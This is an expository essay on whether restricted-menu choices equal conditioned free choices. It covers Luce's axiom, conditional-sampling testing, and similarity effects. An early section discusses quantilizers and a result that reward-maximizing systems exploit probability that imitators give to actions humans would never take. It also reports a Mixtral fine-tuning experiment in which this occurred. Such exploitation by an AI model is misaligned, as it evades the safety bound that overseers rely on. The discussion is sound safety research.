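# Do human choices from a restricted menu match unrestricted behavior conditioned on that menu?

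## Two ways to learn what people do within a small set of actions

Researchers can learn how people behave within a small set of actions in two ways. They can watch people who are free to do anything and keep only the occasions when someone chose an action in the set, or they can tell people to choose only from the set. Both methods give the share of choices that went to each action, but these shares often differ between the two methods. Economists and psychologists study this difference as part of the theory of choice. It now matters in practice too, because the second method is far cheaper than the first, and some ways of checking AI systems that imitate people would depend on it.

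A canteen will do as an example. It sells curry, sandwiches, salad and soup, and on an ordinary day 100 customers buy 40 curries, 30 sandwiches, 20 salads and 10 soups. Call the full menu T and write P_T(x) for the probability that a customer facing T takes x, so that P_T(salad) is 0.2. Let S be the smaller menu of salad and soup. Its total probability, P_T(S), is 0.3. To learn how people divide between salad and soup, an observer can ignore the other 70 customers and look at these 30, of whom two thirds took salad and one third soup. This is the conditioned distribution:

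P_T(x | S) = P_T(x) / P_T(S), for each x in S.

The next day the canteen has no curry or sandwiches, so all 100 customers have to pick salad or soup. Their choices give the restricted-menu distribution, P_S(x). Suppose the 30 who had salad or soup the day before make the same choice again, the 40 curry eaters take soup because they want something hot, and the 30 sandwich eaters take salad. The canteen then sells 50 of each.

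The usual measure of such a gap is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Here it is half of (1/6 + 1/6), or about 0.17. The restriction error is the total variation distance between the restricted-menu distribution and the conditioned distribution for the same S.

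A little algebra shows where the error comes from. As long as the people who would have acted within S anyway keep to their choice, the restricted-menu distribution is a mixture of their choices and those of the displaced customers, and

restriction error = (1 − P_T(S)) × (distance between the displaced customers' choices and the conditioned distribution).

In the canteen, the error is 0.7 × 0.24. It would have been zero if the 70 displaced customers had also split two to one in favor of salad. (Under Luce's choice axiom, restricting a menu and conditioning on it always give the same probabilities.) Rare actions are the hard case because they make the first factor large. If people enter S once in 100,000 occasions, that factor is almost exactly 1. If 100,000 people are told to choose from S, only about one of them would have done so unprompted.

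### Why anyone wants the conditioned distribution

Researchers can count common actions, such as eating lunch, without any theory. Much of the interest in rare actions comes from proposals to build AI systems on a model of human behavior. An imitator is a model trained to act with the same probabilities as the people it learned from. A perfect imitator would be as safe as those people but no more capable, so some designers start with an imitator and then adjust it to pursue a goal.

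Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a cautious way to pursue a goal, called the quantilizer, which is described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). It starts from a base distribution, for instance actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal and picks at random from the best-rated fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, a property that Carey (2019) sets out formally in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* This limits the expected harm, summed over all actions, to at most ten times that of the base distribution for a quantilizer that uses the top tenth, and at most a hundred times for one that uses the top hundredth.

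The guarantee is therefore relative to the base distribution, which in practice is an imitator. Suppose people do some harmful thing once in 100,000 occasions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 built on their true behavior would do it at most once in 1,000. If the imitator mistakenly gives the action a probability of 1 in 1,000, that limit rises to 1 in 10. Yet over the full menu, the mistake can add only about 0.001 to the total variation distance between the imitator and the humans, which an ordinary comparison would easily miss. More demonstrations help, but slowly. Carey notes that real quantilizers have access only to samples from the base distribution, and the experiments in that paper used between 380 and 3,835 recorded demonstrations per task. Even the largest of those collections would have less than a 4% chance of including a behavior that appears once in 100,000 demonstrations.

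There is also an argument that even a good imitator should be expected to give too much probability to actions people would never take. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied systems that maximize a reward while paying a penalty for straying from an imitator, a common way to fine-tune language models. Their imitator is an idealized Bayesian one, which weighs every computable hypothesis about how the humans behave. Each hypothesis has a sibling in which the humans behave identically until some event that has never yet happened, and from then on pursue the reward by whatever means work. No data from before the event can separate the two. If the sibling takes Δ more bits to write down, it keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight, however much of that data accumulates. So in novel situations the imitator gives real probability to actions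 the humans would never take, and an optimizer can exploit that probability with little penalty. This is a theorem about an ideal that no real system reaches, but Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model against an actual predictive model, Mixtral-8x7B. The optimizer exploited the probability that Mixtral still gave to simple behaviors, with results they judged bad, though not catastrophic.

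Catching such errors requires knowing what people do within the rare set. The direct way to find out is to observe free choices and keep only those that fall in S. Each usable sample then takes 1/P_T(S) observations on average, so if P_T(S) is 1 in 100,000, a thousand samples take about 100 million observations. Even with a thousand samples, an observer can estimate a share near one half only to within about three percentage points.

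### Conditional-sampling oracles

Theoretical computer scientists have studied a version of the case where an investigator never has to wait for an action in the set to occur. In 2012, two groups independently defined the same idealized source of data, the conditional-sampling oracle, in *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (Canonne, Ron and Servedio, 2012) and *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2012). The oracle accepts any set S and returns one element x of it, drawn with probability P_T(x)/P_T(S) and independently of all earlier draws. Each draw takes one query, however rare S is.

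The standard test problem is uniformity. An investigator must tell whether N possible outcomes are all equally likely or whether their distribution is at least ε away from uniform in total variation distance, and must be right at least two times in three. With plain samples, this takes on the order of √N/ε² of them. To see where the √N comes from, compare the uniform distribution with one that is uniform over a randomly chosen half of the outcomes and never produces the rest. The two look the same until some outcome comes up twice, and repeats only start to appear after about √N draws, or about a million draws for a trillion outcomes.

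The same case is easy with an oracle. A tester draws one outcome, x, from the full distribution, picks another, y, at random from the full list, and requests ten draws from the pair {x, y}. If the distribution is uniform, both outcomes will almost certainly appear. If it covers only half the list, about half the time y has probability zero and all ten draws return x. A few repetitions are enough to tell the two apart, however large N is. Other departures from uniformity are harder to detect, but Canonne and colleagues proved that roughly 1/ε² pair requests are always enough, and that using larger sets cannot reduce that number much.

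Testers also face two harder problems. One is comparing an unknown distribution with one whose probabilities they can look up, as when an imitator's probabilities are available. The other is comparing two unknown distributions, as when the imitator only produces samples. The counts below come from *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* (Kamath, 2026) and leave out constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

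| Question | Plain samples | Conditional samples, all sets fixed in advance | Conditional samples, each set chosen after seeing earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the distribution uniform? | √N/ε² | log N/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Does it match a known distribution? | √N/ε² | log N/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Do two unknown distributions match? | the larger of N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √N/ε² | log N/ε² | log log N/ε + 1/ε⁵ |

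The number of samples in the bottom right corner must grow with N. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and Kumar (2023) proved in *Tight Lower Bound on Equivalence Testing in Conditional Sampling Model* that on the order of log log N samples are necessary. This growth hardly matters in practice, since log log N is about 5 for a trillion outcomes. Some properties of distributions remain hard to test even with conditioning. Chakraborty and colleagues constructed examples that take on the order of N conditional samples.

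Draws from within S show how people divide among the actions in S, but not how often they choose any action in S. To estimate that when the actions are rare, an investigator can use a series of nested sets. If each of five sets has a tenth of the probability of the one before, the last has probability 1 in 100,000, and each tenth is easy to measure with draws from the set above it. About 4,500 draws per step, 22,500 in all, would estimate the final probability to within roughly 10%, while direct observation would need about 10 million. Adar (2026), in *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples*, analyzed a method of this type for outcomes made of n binary parts. Estimating the probability of one outcome takes on the order of n²/ε² samples, where ε is now the relative error, and Adar proved that methods that condition only on an outcome's opening parts cannot do better.

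### Kinds of query

A general query allows any set of actions. This is convenient in proofs but awkward elsewhere, because when an action has many parts, the set may be too large to write down. Researchers have therefore studied weaker oracles, which allow only certain kinds of sets. Suppose the action is a lunch order made up of a main dish, a side and a drink. A pairwise query offers two complete orders, and the oracle returns one of them. A subcube query fixes some parts and leaves the rest free. For example, if the main dish is fixed as curry, the oracle returns a side and a drink. A single-coordinate query fixes every part but one, so if curry and rice are fixed, the oracle returns only a drink.

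Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty (2018) were the first to study subcube queries, in *Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples*. Their version is slightly broader because it also lets the investigator limit a part to several permitted values. They argued that conditioning on arbitrary sets may not be feasible for outcomes with many parts, whereas fixing some parts is often natural. For example, attackers who tamper with a cryptographic device fix some of its bits and test the resulting distribution, and someone checking a program that generates random solutions to a logic problem could fix some of the variables.

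Subcube queries are weaker, but they still make uniformity testing much more efficient. For n parts with two values each there are 2^n outcomes, and plain uniformity testing takes about 2^(n/2)/ε² samples. *Random Restrictions of High-Dimensional Distributions and Uniformity Testing with Subcube Conditioning* (Canonne, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reduces this to about √n/ε² subcube queries. At n = 100, the factor that depends on n falls from about 10^15 to 10. *Uniformity Testing over Hypergrids with Subcube Conditioning* (Chen and Marcussen, 2023) extends the result to parts with up to m values, but multiplies the number of queries by a factor of m^21. That factor exceeds ten billion when m is 3, so for now the extension shows how the number of queries grows with n but is not practical to use. Chen and Marcussen expect a tighter analysis to shrink the factor.

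Single-coordinate queries require additional data and assumptions. *Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* (Blanca, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares an unknown distribution with a known one using on the order of n/ε such queries together with plain samples. (Here ε measures Kullback–Leibler divergence, another gauge of the difference between distributions.) The known distribution has to satisfy a condition that, roughly, makes any overall difference show up in at least one part when the others are fixed. Without this condition, the queries can miss a difference. For example, if everyone orders either an entirely hot lunch or an entirely cold one, fixing two parts settles the third, so no number of single-coordinate queries will reveal how many people prefer hot lunches.

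### What an experimenter can ask for

All of these counts depend on true conditioned samples, which an experimenter would need some way to get. Canonne and colleagues suggested growing bacteria in an environment that only certain cells survive. Chakraborty and colleagues pointed to pollsters, who question one social group at a time. The pollster's condition restricts who gets asked, so someone who interviews only people over sixty hears the answers those people would have given anyway. When a condition instead restricts what people may do, those who would have done something else are still present and have to choose from the actions allowed.

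Psychologists have used people as samplers all the same. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, describe an established method in which participants repeatedly choose between two stimuli, in effect answering pairwise queries. In their own method a participant moves a slider that changes one feature of a stimulus, such as the hue of a color that should match the word "lavender", while the other features stay fixed. That is a single-coordinate query, and they report 25 experiments with 5,178 participants. They are open about the assumption that this requires. Each option i has a fixed value ℓ_i, to which the participant adds independent random noise of a particular shape before taking the best. The probability of choosing i is then

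e^(γℓ_i) / Σ_j e^(γℓ_j),

where j runs over the available options and γ is larger when the noise is smaller. If choices follow this formula, taking options away only removes terms from the sum and leaves the ratios between the remaining options alone, so restricting the menu is the same as conditioning. Harrison and colleagues checked their results by having new participants rate how well the sampled stimuli fitted the target. Good ratings are evidence that the method finds convincing lavenders, but they do not test the formula.

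Chakraborty and colleagues needed a similar assumption for a lottery machine. They proposed conditioning on a set of numbers by loading only the balls with those numbers. They noted that this works provided each ball's chance depends separately on that ball's physical characteristics. If some balls tended to stick together, removing a few could change the odds among the rest. Similarly, removing the curry and the sandwiches from the canteen changed the odds of salad against soup from 2:1 to 1:1.

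## Luce's choice axiom: when restricting equals conditioning

Two thirds of the canteen customers who freely took salad or soup chose salad, but the share fell to half once the other dishes were gone. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that rules out such shifts. Take any menu T and any smaller menu S inside it, and suppose that every option has some chance of winning against every other in a two-way choice. Then for each x in S,

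P_T(x) = P_T(S) × P_S(x).

Under Luce's choice axiom, the probability of choosing an item x, such as salad, from the full menu T equals the probability of choosing something in S from T, times the probability of choosing x when only S is offered. Dividing both sides by P_T(S) gives P_S(x) = P_T(x)/P_T(S), which is the full-menu distribution conditioned on S. So the axiom holds for T and S exactly when the restriction error is zero.

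Data can violate Luce's axiom, even though its equation looks like the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities. That rule, P_T(x) = P_T(S) × P_T(x | S), concerns a single distribution and is true by the definition of P_T(x | S). Luce replaced P_T(x | S) with P_S(x), which comes from a different experiment with a different menu. In the canteen, 0.2 = 0.3 × 2/3 follows from the multiplication rule alone. The axiom also predicts that salad's share on the small menu will be 2/3, and this prediction was wrong.

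### Three forms of the axiom

When all probabilities are positive, the axiom has two other common forms, and a few lines of algebra show that all three are equivalent.

Write the product rule once for x and once for y, and divide. P_T(S) cancels, which leaves

P_T(x) / P_T(y) = P_S(x) / P_S(y).

The odds of x against y are the same on T as on S. Since every menu that contains both options also contains the pair {x, y}, the odds on every such menu equal the odds on the pair. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. (The economist Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name concerns only which options people might choose from a menu, whereas Luce's concerns how often they choose each.)

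Now let T be the full menu and give each option the weight v(x) = P_T(x). Constant odds mean that P_S(y) = P_S(x) × v(y)/v(x) for every y in S. Adding these equations up over all y in S gives 1 on the left, and rearranging gives

P_S(x) = v(x) / Σ_{y in S} v(y).

Each option's share is its weight divided by the total weight on the menu. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so doubling all of them doesn't change the shares.

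In the product rule, P_T(S) is the total weight in S divided by the total weight in T. Multiplying it by P_S(x) cancels the total for S and leaves v(x) divided by the total for T, which is P_T(x).

Writing the weights as exponentials, v(x) = e^(u(x)), turns the formula into the multinomial logit model of economics and the "softmax" of machine learning. Harrison and colleagues assumed this formula when they used people as samplers. Every logistic regression on discrete choice data also assumes it implicitly, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus*.

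If the canteen's customers obeyed the axiom, with weights of 4 for curry, 3 for sandwiches, 2 for salad and 1 for soup, they would choose as follows.

| Menu | Curry | Sandwiches | Salad | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| No curry | – | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| No sandwiches | 57.1% | – | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Curry and soup | 80% | – | – | 20% |
| Salad and soup | – | – | 66.7% | 33.3% |

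When the curry runs out, its 40 percentage points go to the other dishes in proportion to their weights: 20 to sandwiches, 13.3 to salad and 6.7 to soup. The axiom therefore requires the curry eaters, as a group, to divide among the remaining dishes in the same proportions as the other customers. This is a strong assumption. Four options make 11 menus with at least two options each, and describing how people choose from all of them takes 17 numbers without any theory (one for each pair, two for each set of three, and three for the full menu) but only three under the axiom.

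### Actions that nobody chooses

The algebra above divides by probabilities, so it fails when they are zero. If no customer ever takes salad or soup from the full menu, the probability of either one, conditional on taking one of the two, is 0/0. But if the canteen removes the curry and the sandwiches, hungry customers will still take salad or soup.

In 1955 the mathematician Alfréd Rényi had published a version of probability theory that allows for this. The usual theory starts from one distribution and obtains conditional probabilities by division. Rényi started from a whole family of distributions, one for each condition G that an investigator might impose, including conditions of probability zero. Each distribution p_G must give G itself probability 1. And whenever E lies within F and F within G, the family must satisfy a chain rule:

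p_G(E) = p_G(F) × p_F(E).

Mathematicians call such a family a conditional probability space. If the conditions are menus, the chain rule is the product rule. Luce briefly noted this connection for positive probabilities, and Yang and Brandenburger (2026) start from it in *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*. If p_G(F) is zero, the chain rule becomes 0 = 0 × p_F(E). This is true for any p_F, so the choice probabilities under G do not constrain those under F.

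In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) showed that, when some probabilities may be zero, choices obey the product rule if and only if they meet two conditions. First, the options that people sometimes choose from a menu must be the best ones on it under a fixed ranking, which may contain ties. Second, people must break ties by consistent conditioning, where each tied option has a fixed weight and is chosen with probability proportional to it. The first condition is equivalent to the weak axiom of revealed preference, which holds that if a menu S contained in T includes some of the options people choose from T, then those are exactly the options they choose from S.

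Suppose customers rank curry and sandwiches equal first, and salad and soup equal second, with the same weights as before. From the full menu, 4/7 of them take curry and 3/7 take sandwiches. If only salad and soup are left, they split two to one. But if the weights of salad and soup had been 1 and 9, choices from the full menu would have been the same. So even if the axiom holds, no number of choices from the full menu can show how people would divide among options they never take from it, and someone has to offer them a smaller menu to find out.

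The result is different if people sometimes choose from the set but never take one of the actions in it. Let S be sandwiches and salad. On the full menu, 3/7 of the customers choose from S, and all of them take sandwiches, so the conditioned distribution exists and gives salad a share of zero. The axiom then requires that nobody take salad from the restricted menu either. Under the axiom, people can start choosing an action they never choose freely only if the restricted menu removes everything they rank above it.

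Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues connect the case where an option's probability is zero with the case where it is very small, which nobody can tell apart in practice. Let the probability of each option be proportional to v(x) × e^(u(x)/λ), where u is its value under the ranking and λ is the amount of noise in people's choices. Give curry and sandwiches a value of 1, and salad and soup a value of 0. With λ = 0.1, customers take salad or soup about once in 51,000 choices. With λ = 0.05, they do so about once in 1.1 billion, which an observer with a million records could not tell from never. In both cases the split between salad and soup is two to one, whether the observer conditions on those two options or restricts the menu to them. As λ falls to zero, so does the probability that customers choose salad or soup from the full menu. In the limit, the conditional distribution is undefined, but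 the split on the restricted menu is still two to one.

Luce dealt with zero probabilities differently in his 1959 book. There the axiom has a second part, which says that if people never choose an option x over an option y when offered just those two, removing x from a menu containing both must leave the probabilities of the other options unchanged. Luce later described this part as "often ignored", and early critics found it artificial. Horan (2018) defended it in *Threshold Luce Rules*. Together with a requirement that preferences be transitive in a certain sense, the two-part axiom describes someone who first eliminates any option that is clearly worse than another available one, then chooses among the rest with probabilities proportional to their weights.

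People may plausibly choose this way, but restricting need not equal conditioning if they do. Suppose customers eliminate any dish with no more than half the weight of the best one on the menu. Offered curry, sandwiches and salad, with weights of 4, 3 and 2, they eliminate salad, so everyone who doesn't choose curry takes sandwiches. If the curry runs out, salad has more than half the weight of the best remaining dish, and two customers in five take it. The restriction error is 0.4. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues avoid such cases by using an earlier version of the axiom, from 1957, in which the product rule holds for all menus without exception. This version matches "restricting is the same as conditioning", and "Luce's axiom" refers to it from here on.

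### Consistent customers and an inconsistent crowd

Yang and Brandenburger ask when a mixture of consistent choosers is itself consistent. They build the mixture from fixed rules, each of which assigns one option to every menu. When the menu shrinks, a rule must keep the same option if it is still available. Every customer in the original canteen follows such a rule, for instance "curry, or soup if the curry is gone".

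Picking a customer at random amounts to drawing a rule at random. Write Q(E from G) for the probability that the rule drawn assigns an option in E to menu G. The mixture satisfies what Yang and Brandenburger call Conditional Consistency if, whenever E lies within F and F within G,

Q(E from G) = Q(F from G) × Q(E from F).

Dividing by Q(F from G) turns this into the equality of the conditioned and restricted-menu distributions. In the canteen, let E be soup, F salad and soup, and G the full menu. The left side of the original equation is 0.1 and the right side is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, so Conditional Consistency fails even though each customer is consistent.

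Yang and Brandenburger explain this by noting that imposing the chain rule on each person and then mixing the people gives a different result from mixing first and then imposing the rule on the mixture. They arrange the possibilities in four levels, each containing the one before. The last column of the table applies these levels to the canteen, given that customers split 40:30:20:10 on the full menu.

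| Level | What generates the choices | Salad's share when only salad and soup are left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One rule, the same for everybody | Impossible: everyone would take the same dish from the full menu |
| 2 | A mixture of rules that satisfies Conditional Consistency | Exactly 66.7% |
| 3 | Any mixture of rules | Anything from 20% to 90% |
| 4 | A mixture in which some rules may have negative weight | Anything from 0% to 100% |

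At Level 3, the 20 salad eaters and the 10 soup eaters keep their choices, and the 70 displaced customers could each choose either dish. The range of possible salad shares widens as S gets rarer. If people freely chose salad or soup only once in 100,000 occasions, still favoring salad two to one, salad's share on the restricted menu could be anything from less than 0.001% to more than 99.999%. For rare actions, knowing that each individual is consistent gives almost no information about the restriction error.

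Negative weights are a mathematical device, and the resulting choice probabilities still lie between 0 and 1. Negative weights are needed when adding an option raises an existing option's share, as a decoy can. Ordinary mixtures cannot produce this effect, because any rule that assigns salad to the large menu also assigns it to every smaller menu that includes salad, so salad's share cannot fall when the menu shrinks. The economists Serhat Doğan and Kemal Yıldız showed that Level 4 covers every pattern of choice when there are finitely many options and every possible menu is offered.

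Level 3 can also be described in terms of betting. Suppose a bookmaker sells bets that pay 1 if the rule drawn assigns an option in E to menu G, and charges the observed choice probability for each. The choices belong to Level 3 exactly when these prices are coherent, meaning that if one finite collection of bets can never pay more than another, it doesn't cost more either. The canteen's prices are coherent, so coherence is much weaker than Luce's axiom. The standard example of the gap between them is a traveler choosing between a taxi and two buses that differ only in color, and a few coin flips are enough to generate the traveler's choices.

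All choices at Level 2 obey the chain rule, but Yang and Brandenburger do not know whether, for every collection of menus, all choices that obey the chain rule can be built as a mixture of fixed rules. Such choices can be built this way if there are countably many options and people may face any finite menu, because Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues showed that choices obeying the chain rule then always come from a random ranking.

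### Why the axiom appeals as a norm

Looking back in 1977, Luce called the axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality" and thought this was perhaps its greatest strength. If a customer prefers salad to soup when curry is also on the menu, switching to soup because the curry ran out would look like a mistake, since neither the salad nor the soup has changed. Luce's axiom applies the same idea to how often people choose each option. The theorem of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues supports his view that the axiom is rational, because it shows that anyone who obeys the axiom chooses only options that are best under some ranking.

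But the support covers only half of the axiom. Rationality requires choosing the best available option, if it requires anything, though it is much less clear that it requires breaking ties consistently. A customer who is indifferent between salad and soup loses nothing by choosing salad two-thirds of the time on one menu and half the time on another. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that the weights may capture things with no bearing on how good the options are, such as previous experiences and mental associations. These may well change with the menu. The restriction error depends on the tie-breaking half of the axiom because it compares frequencies.

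The axiom is not a plausible norm for a group, because a group can violate it without anyone making a mistake. The curry eaters in the canteen wanted something hot, so they had good reason to prefer soup to salad. It would be odd to call them collectively irrational just because most of the people who chose salad or soup from the full menu wanted salad. Data on unrestricted choices usually come from many people, or from one person in many moods, so a violation of the axiom in such data need not mean that anyone chose badly.

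As early as 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu challenged the axiom as a description of human choice, objecting in a review of Luce's book that it mishandles near-duplicate options. Horan also objects that the version with positive weights requires people to choose every option now and then, however bad it is compared with the others. Researchers still use the formula, largely because it needs only one weight per option, and weights estimated from whatever menus are available give a prediction for every other menu.

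### Checking the axiom with only some menus

Those predictions are useful only if the axiom roughly holds, and few experiments can check it in full. Even ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more. The classical tests need data on either all menus or all pairs, which experimenters rarely have. Suppose the canteen has data on one menu of curry, sandwiches and salad, and on three menus that each pair one of those dishes with soup. None of these menus contains another, so the product rule cannot be tested. A standard test based on pairs cannot be used either, because the three pairs do not form the closed loop it requires.

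Alós-Ferrer and Mihm found a test for fixed weights that works for any collection of menus. It multiplies the choice odds around a loop of options, where each step joins two options that people choose from a common menu. If every option has a fixed weight, the product is 1, because each weight appears once on top and once on the bottom. With the earlier weights, the odds are 4/3 for curry against sandwiches on the menu of three, 3/1 for sandwiches against soup, and 1/4 for soup against curry, which multiply to 1. If instead curry did better than sandwiches against soup but sold less than sandwiches on the menu of three, no weights could fit the data. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm also proved the converse, that fixed weights exist if the product is 1 around every such loop in the data.

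Some experiments therefore cannot test the formula. A common design in economics and psychology pairs each option only with the same reference option. Such data contain no loops that combine different menus, so some set of weights will fit them perfectly, whatever people do. The experimenter still gets a weight for every option and a prediction for every menu, but the perfect fit is no evidence that the predictions are right. Adding one menu that creates such a loop makes a test possible.

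Records of free behavior have the same limitation. They cover a single menu, T, so they determine all the weights without testing whether the weights carry over to other menus. For every restricted menu S, the weights predict the conditioned distribution. Collecting choices from one S creates loops that run from x to y on T and back from y to x on S, and each loop tests whether the odds of x against y are the same on both menus. Passing these tests is evidence only about that S, because another set might contain options whose odds change.

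A loop between T and S also needs at least two options that people choose from both menus. If no one ever freely chose an action in S, there is no loop, and the data from T cannot confirm or contradict the data from S.

Even when there are loops, experimenters need to check zeros separately. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm allow people to ignore any options on any menu, for any reason, and test only the odds among the options people do choose. The customers who eliminated salad whenever there was curry would pass this test even with data from every menu, because the odds match the weights wherever two dishes both sell. But these customers' restriction error for sandwiches and salad is 0.4. To detect it, an experimenter has to compare which options people ever choose from each menu, and notice that nobody took salad when there was curry, even though sandwiches were selling, but some people took it once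 the curry was gone.

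## Similar options and mixed populations

The split between salad and soup changed when the canteen ran out of curry and sandwiches, though nobody made a mistake or changed their tastes. Such shifts are normal in a random utility model, where each choice starts with a randomly drawn ranking of all the options and the person takes the highest-ranked option available. The draw may represent a different customer each time, or one customer whose tastes vary from day to day. In both cases, the menu doesn't affect the ranking.

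Both distributions over S then come from the same rankings. Restricting the menu counts how often each member of S ranks above the others in S, across all the rankings. Conditioning does the same count after discarding every ranking whose overall favorite is outside S. The results agree only if knowing that someone's overall favorite is in S gives no clue about which member of S they like best.

### Red bus, blue bus

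Debreu's 1960 objection describes a case where there is an obvious clue. As Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) retell it in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, a music lover usually picks a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony over one of the Debussy quartet. When a second recording of the Eighth is added, by the same orchestra under another conductor, the two Beethoven recordings split the Beethoven choices and Debussy becomes the most likely single choice. If Beethoven's share was 60% at first, the shares on the larger menu might be 30%, 30% and 40%. Conditioning on Debussy and the first Beethoven recording then gives Debussy 57%, so an observer would wrongly infer that Debussy is preferred, when it gets only 40% of choices on a menu of just those two.

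Transport researchers recast the example with a car and two buses that differ only in color. In *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013), the buses leave at the same time, offer the same service and are always nearly empty, so losing one makes no difference to anyone's journey. A traveler might flip a coin to decide between driving and taking the bus, then flip another to pick a color if both buses are running. Four equally likely rankings describe this traveler.

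| Ranking | Probability | Choice from all three | Choice from car and red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, red, blue | 1/4 | Car | Car |
| Car, blue, red | 1/4 | Car | Car |
| Red, blue, car | 1/4 | Red bus | Red bus |
| Blue, red, car | 1/4 | Blue bus | Red bus |

Conditioning on the car and the red bus excludes the last row, and in the remaining rows the traveler drives two-thirds of the time. If the company withdraws the blue bus, the last row is included again, and the traveler drives half the time. The restriction error is 1/6. A logit model fitted to choices from all three options also predicts 2/3 for the car and 1/3 for the red bus.

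The gap between conditioning and restricting grows with the number of bus colors. Suppose half of all trips go by car and the rest divide evenly among K buses that differ only in color. Conditioning on the car and one bus gives the car K/(K+1) of the choices, while restricting the menu to those two options always gives it half. With nine colors, the car's share is 90% under conditioning and 50% under restriction.

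Predicting choices on a large menu from choices on a small one also goes wrong. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) applies Luce's formula to a train with a value of 1 and K identical buses with a value of 0.9. The train's predicted share of choices is 52% with one bus, 10% with ten, and about 1% with a hundred, although the added buses offer nothing new.

Luce's axiom requires the blue bus riders to divide two to one in favor of the car, because the other travelers do. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) describes this flaw as too much substitutability. The axiom does not account for a red bus being a much closer substitute for a blue bus than a car is.

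### Partial similarity

Few real options are duplicates, but similar options produce the same effect. The psychologist Amos Tversky named this the similarity effect. A new option takes a disproportionate share of its choices from the options that resemble it, so removing an option disproportionately benefits similar ones. If an action in S has close substitutes outside S, people told to choose from S will take it more often than the conditioned distribution implies, unless the other actions in S have equally close substitutes outside it.

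Tversky (1972) explained the effect in *Elimination by aspects* by treating each option as a set of aspects, such as "convenient" or "good for the environment". The person selects an aspect with probability proportional to its weight, eliminates every option without it, and repeats this until one option is left.

Suppose the car has aspects of its own with a total weight of 5. The buses share aspects with a weight of 4, and each also has aspects of its own with a weight of 1 (the red one has better seats, say, and the blue one better heating). The weights add up to 11. The traveler takes the red bus if its own aspects come up first, or if a shared bus aspect comes up first and the red bus then beats the blue one, which happens half the time:

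P_T(red bus) = (1 + 4 × 1/2) / 11 = 3/11.

The blue bus also has a probability of 3/11 and the car has 5/11, so conditioning on the car and the red bus gives the car 5/8, or 62.5%. On the restricted menu, the red bus shares no aspects with the other option. Its aspects have a total weight of 5, the same as the car's, so each is chosen half the time and the restriction error is 0.125. If each bus keeps a total weight of 5, the error is zero when the buses share none of it, because choices then follow Luce's formula, and 1/6 when they share all of it, because they are then duplicates again.

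Elimination by aspects is also a random utility model, so it can describe people with stable preferences even though attention in the theory jumps from aspect to aspect. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) derived it in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* by giving each aspect an independent random utility, and the logit model is a special case.

Economists more often handle similarity with the nested logit model, which sorts options into groups called nests. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021) studied a general version in *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit*. A person first chooses a nest, with probability proportional to a weight that depends on which of its members are available, and then applies Luce's formula within it. For an option a in nest X_i and a menu A,

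P_A(a) = [v(A ∩ X_i) / Σ_j v(A ∩ X_j)] × [u(a) / Σ_{b in A ∩ X_i} u(b)],

where v is the weight of what remains of a nest and u the weight of a single option.

Under this formula, restricting is safe for some sets. If S lies inside one nest, the odds between its members are ratios of u, so they stay the same. If S consists of whole nests, removing the others doesn't change the odds between those that remain. Errors arise when S contains some but not all of a nest's options, along with options from elsewhere, as in the set of car and red bus. The set of red bus and blue bus lies inside one nest, and both methods give an even split.

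In the usual nested logit, v is the total weight of a nest's available members, raised to a power η. Setting η to 1 for every nest gives Luce's formula, and as η approaches 0, extra members add almost nothing to a nest. If the car and each bus have equal weights and η is 0.5 for the buses, the car gets 41% of choices when all three options are available. Conditioning those choices on the car and the red bus gives the car 59%, compared with 50% when only those two are offered. This 9-point error is about half the error for duplicates.

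Applying a nested model still requires knowing which options belong to which nest. Kovach and Tserenjigmid count two options as similar if the odds of choosing one over the other are the same on every menu, and they give a procedure for recovering the nests from choices across menus. Choices from the full menu alone are not enough, because many different groupings fit the same choice shares. Rieskamp and colleagues add that researchers who cannot define the nests in advance should not generalize the model's predictions to new choices.

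Similarity can also distort choices between pairs, which has consequences for larger menus. Rieskamp and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Barbara Mellers and others with three gambles, each worth about 87 cents on average. Gamble A offered a 29% chance of $3, B a 5% chance of $17.50 and C a 9% chance of $9.70. People preferred A to B 59% of the time and B to C 72% of the time. (These percentages were converted from ratings of how strongly people preferred each gamble.) If each gamble had a fixed weight, people would have preferred A to C about 79% of the time, but they did so only 51% of the time. Mellers and a colleague later argued that because B and C have similar odds of winning, people comparing those two look mainly at the prizes, which makes B seem much better than C.

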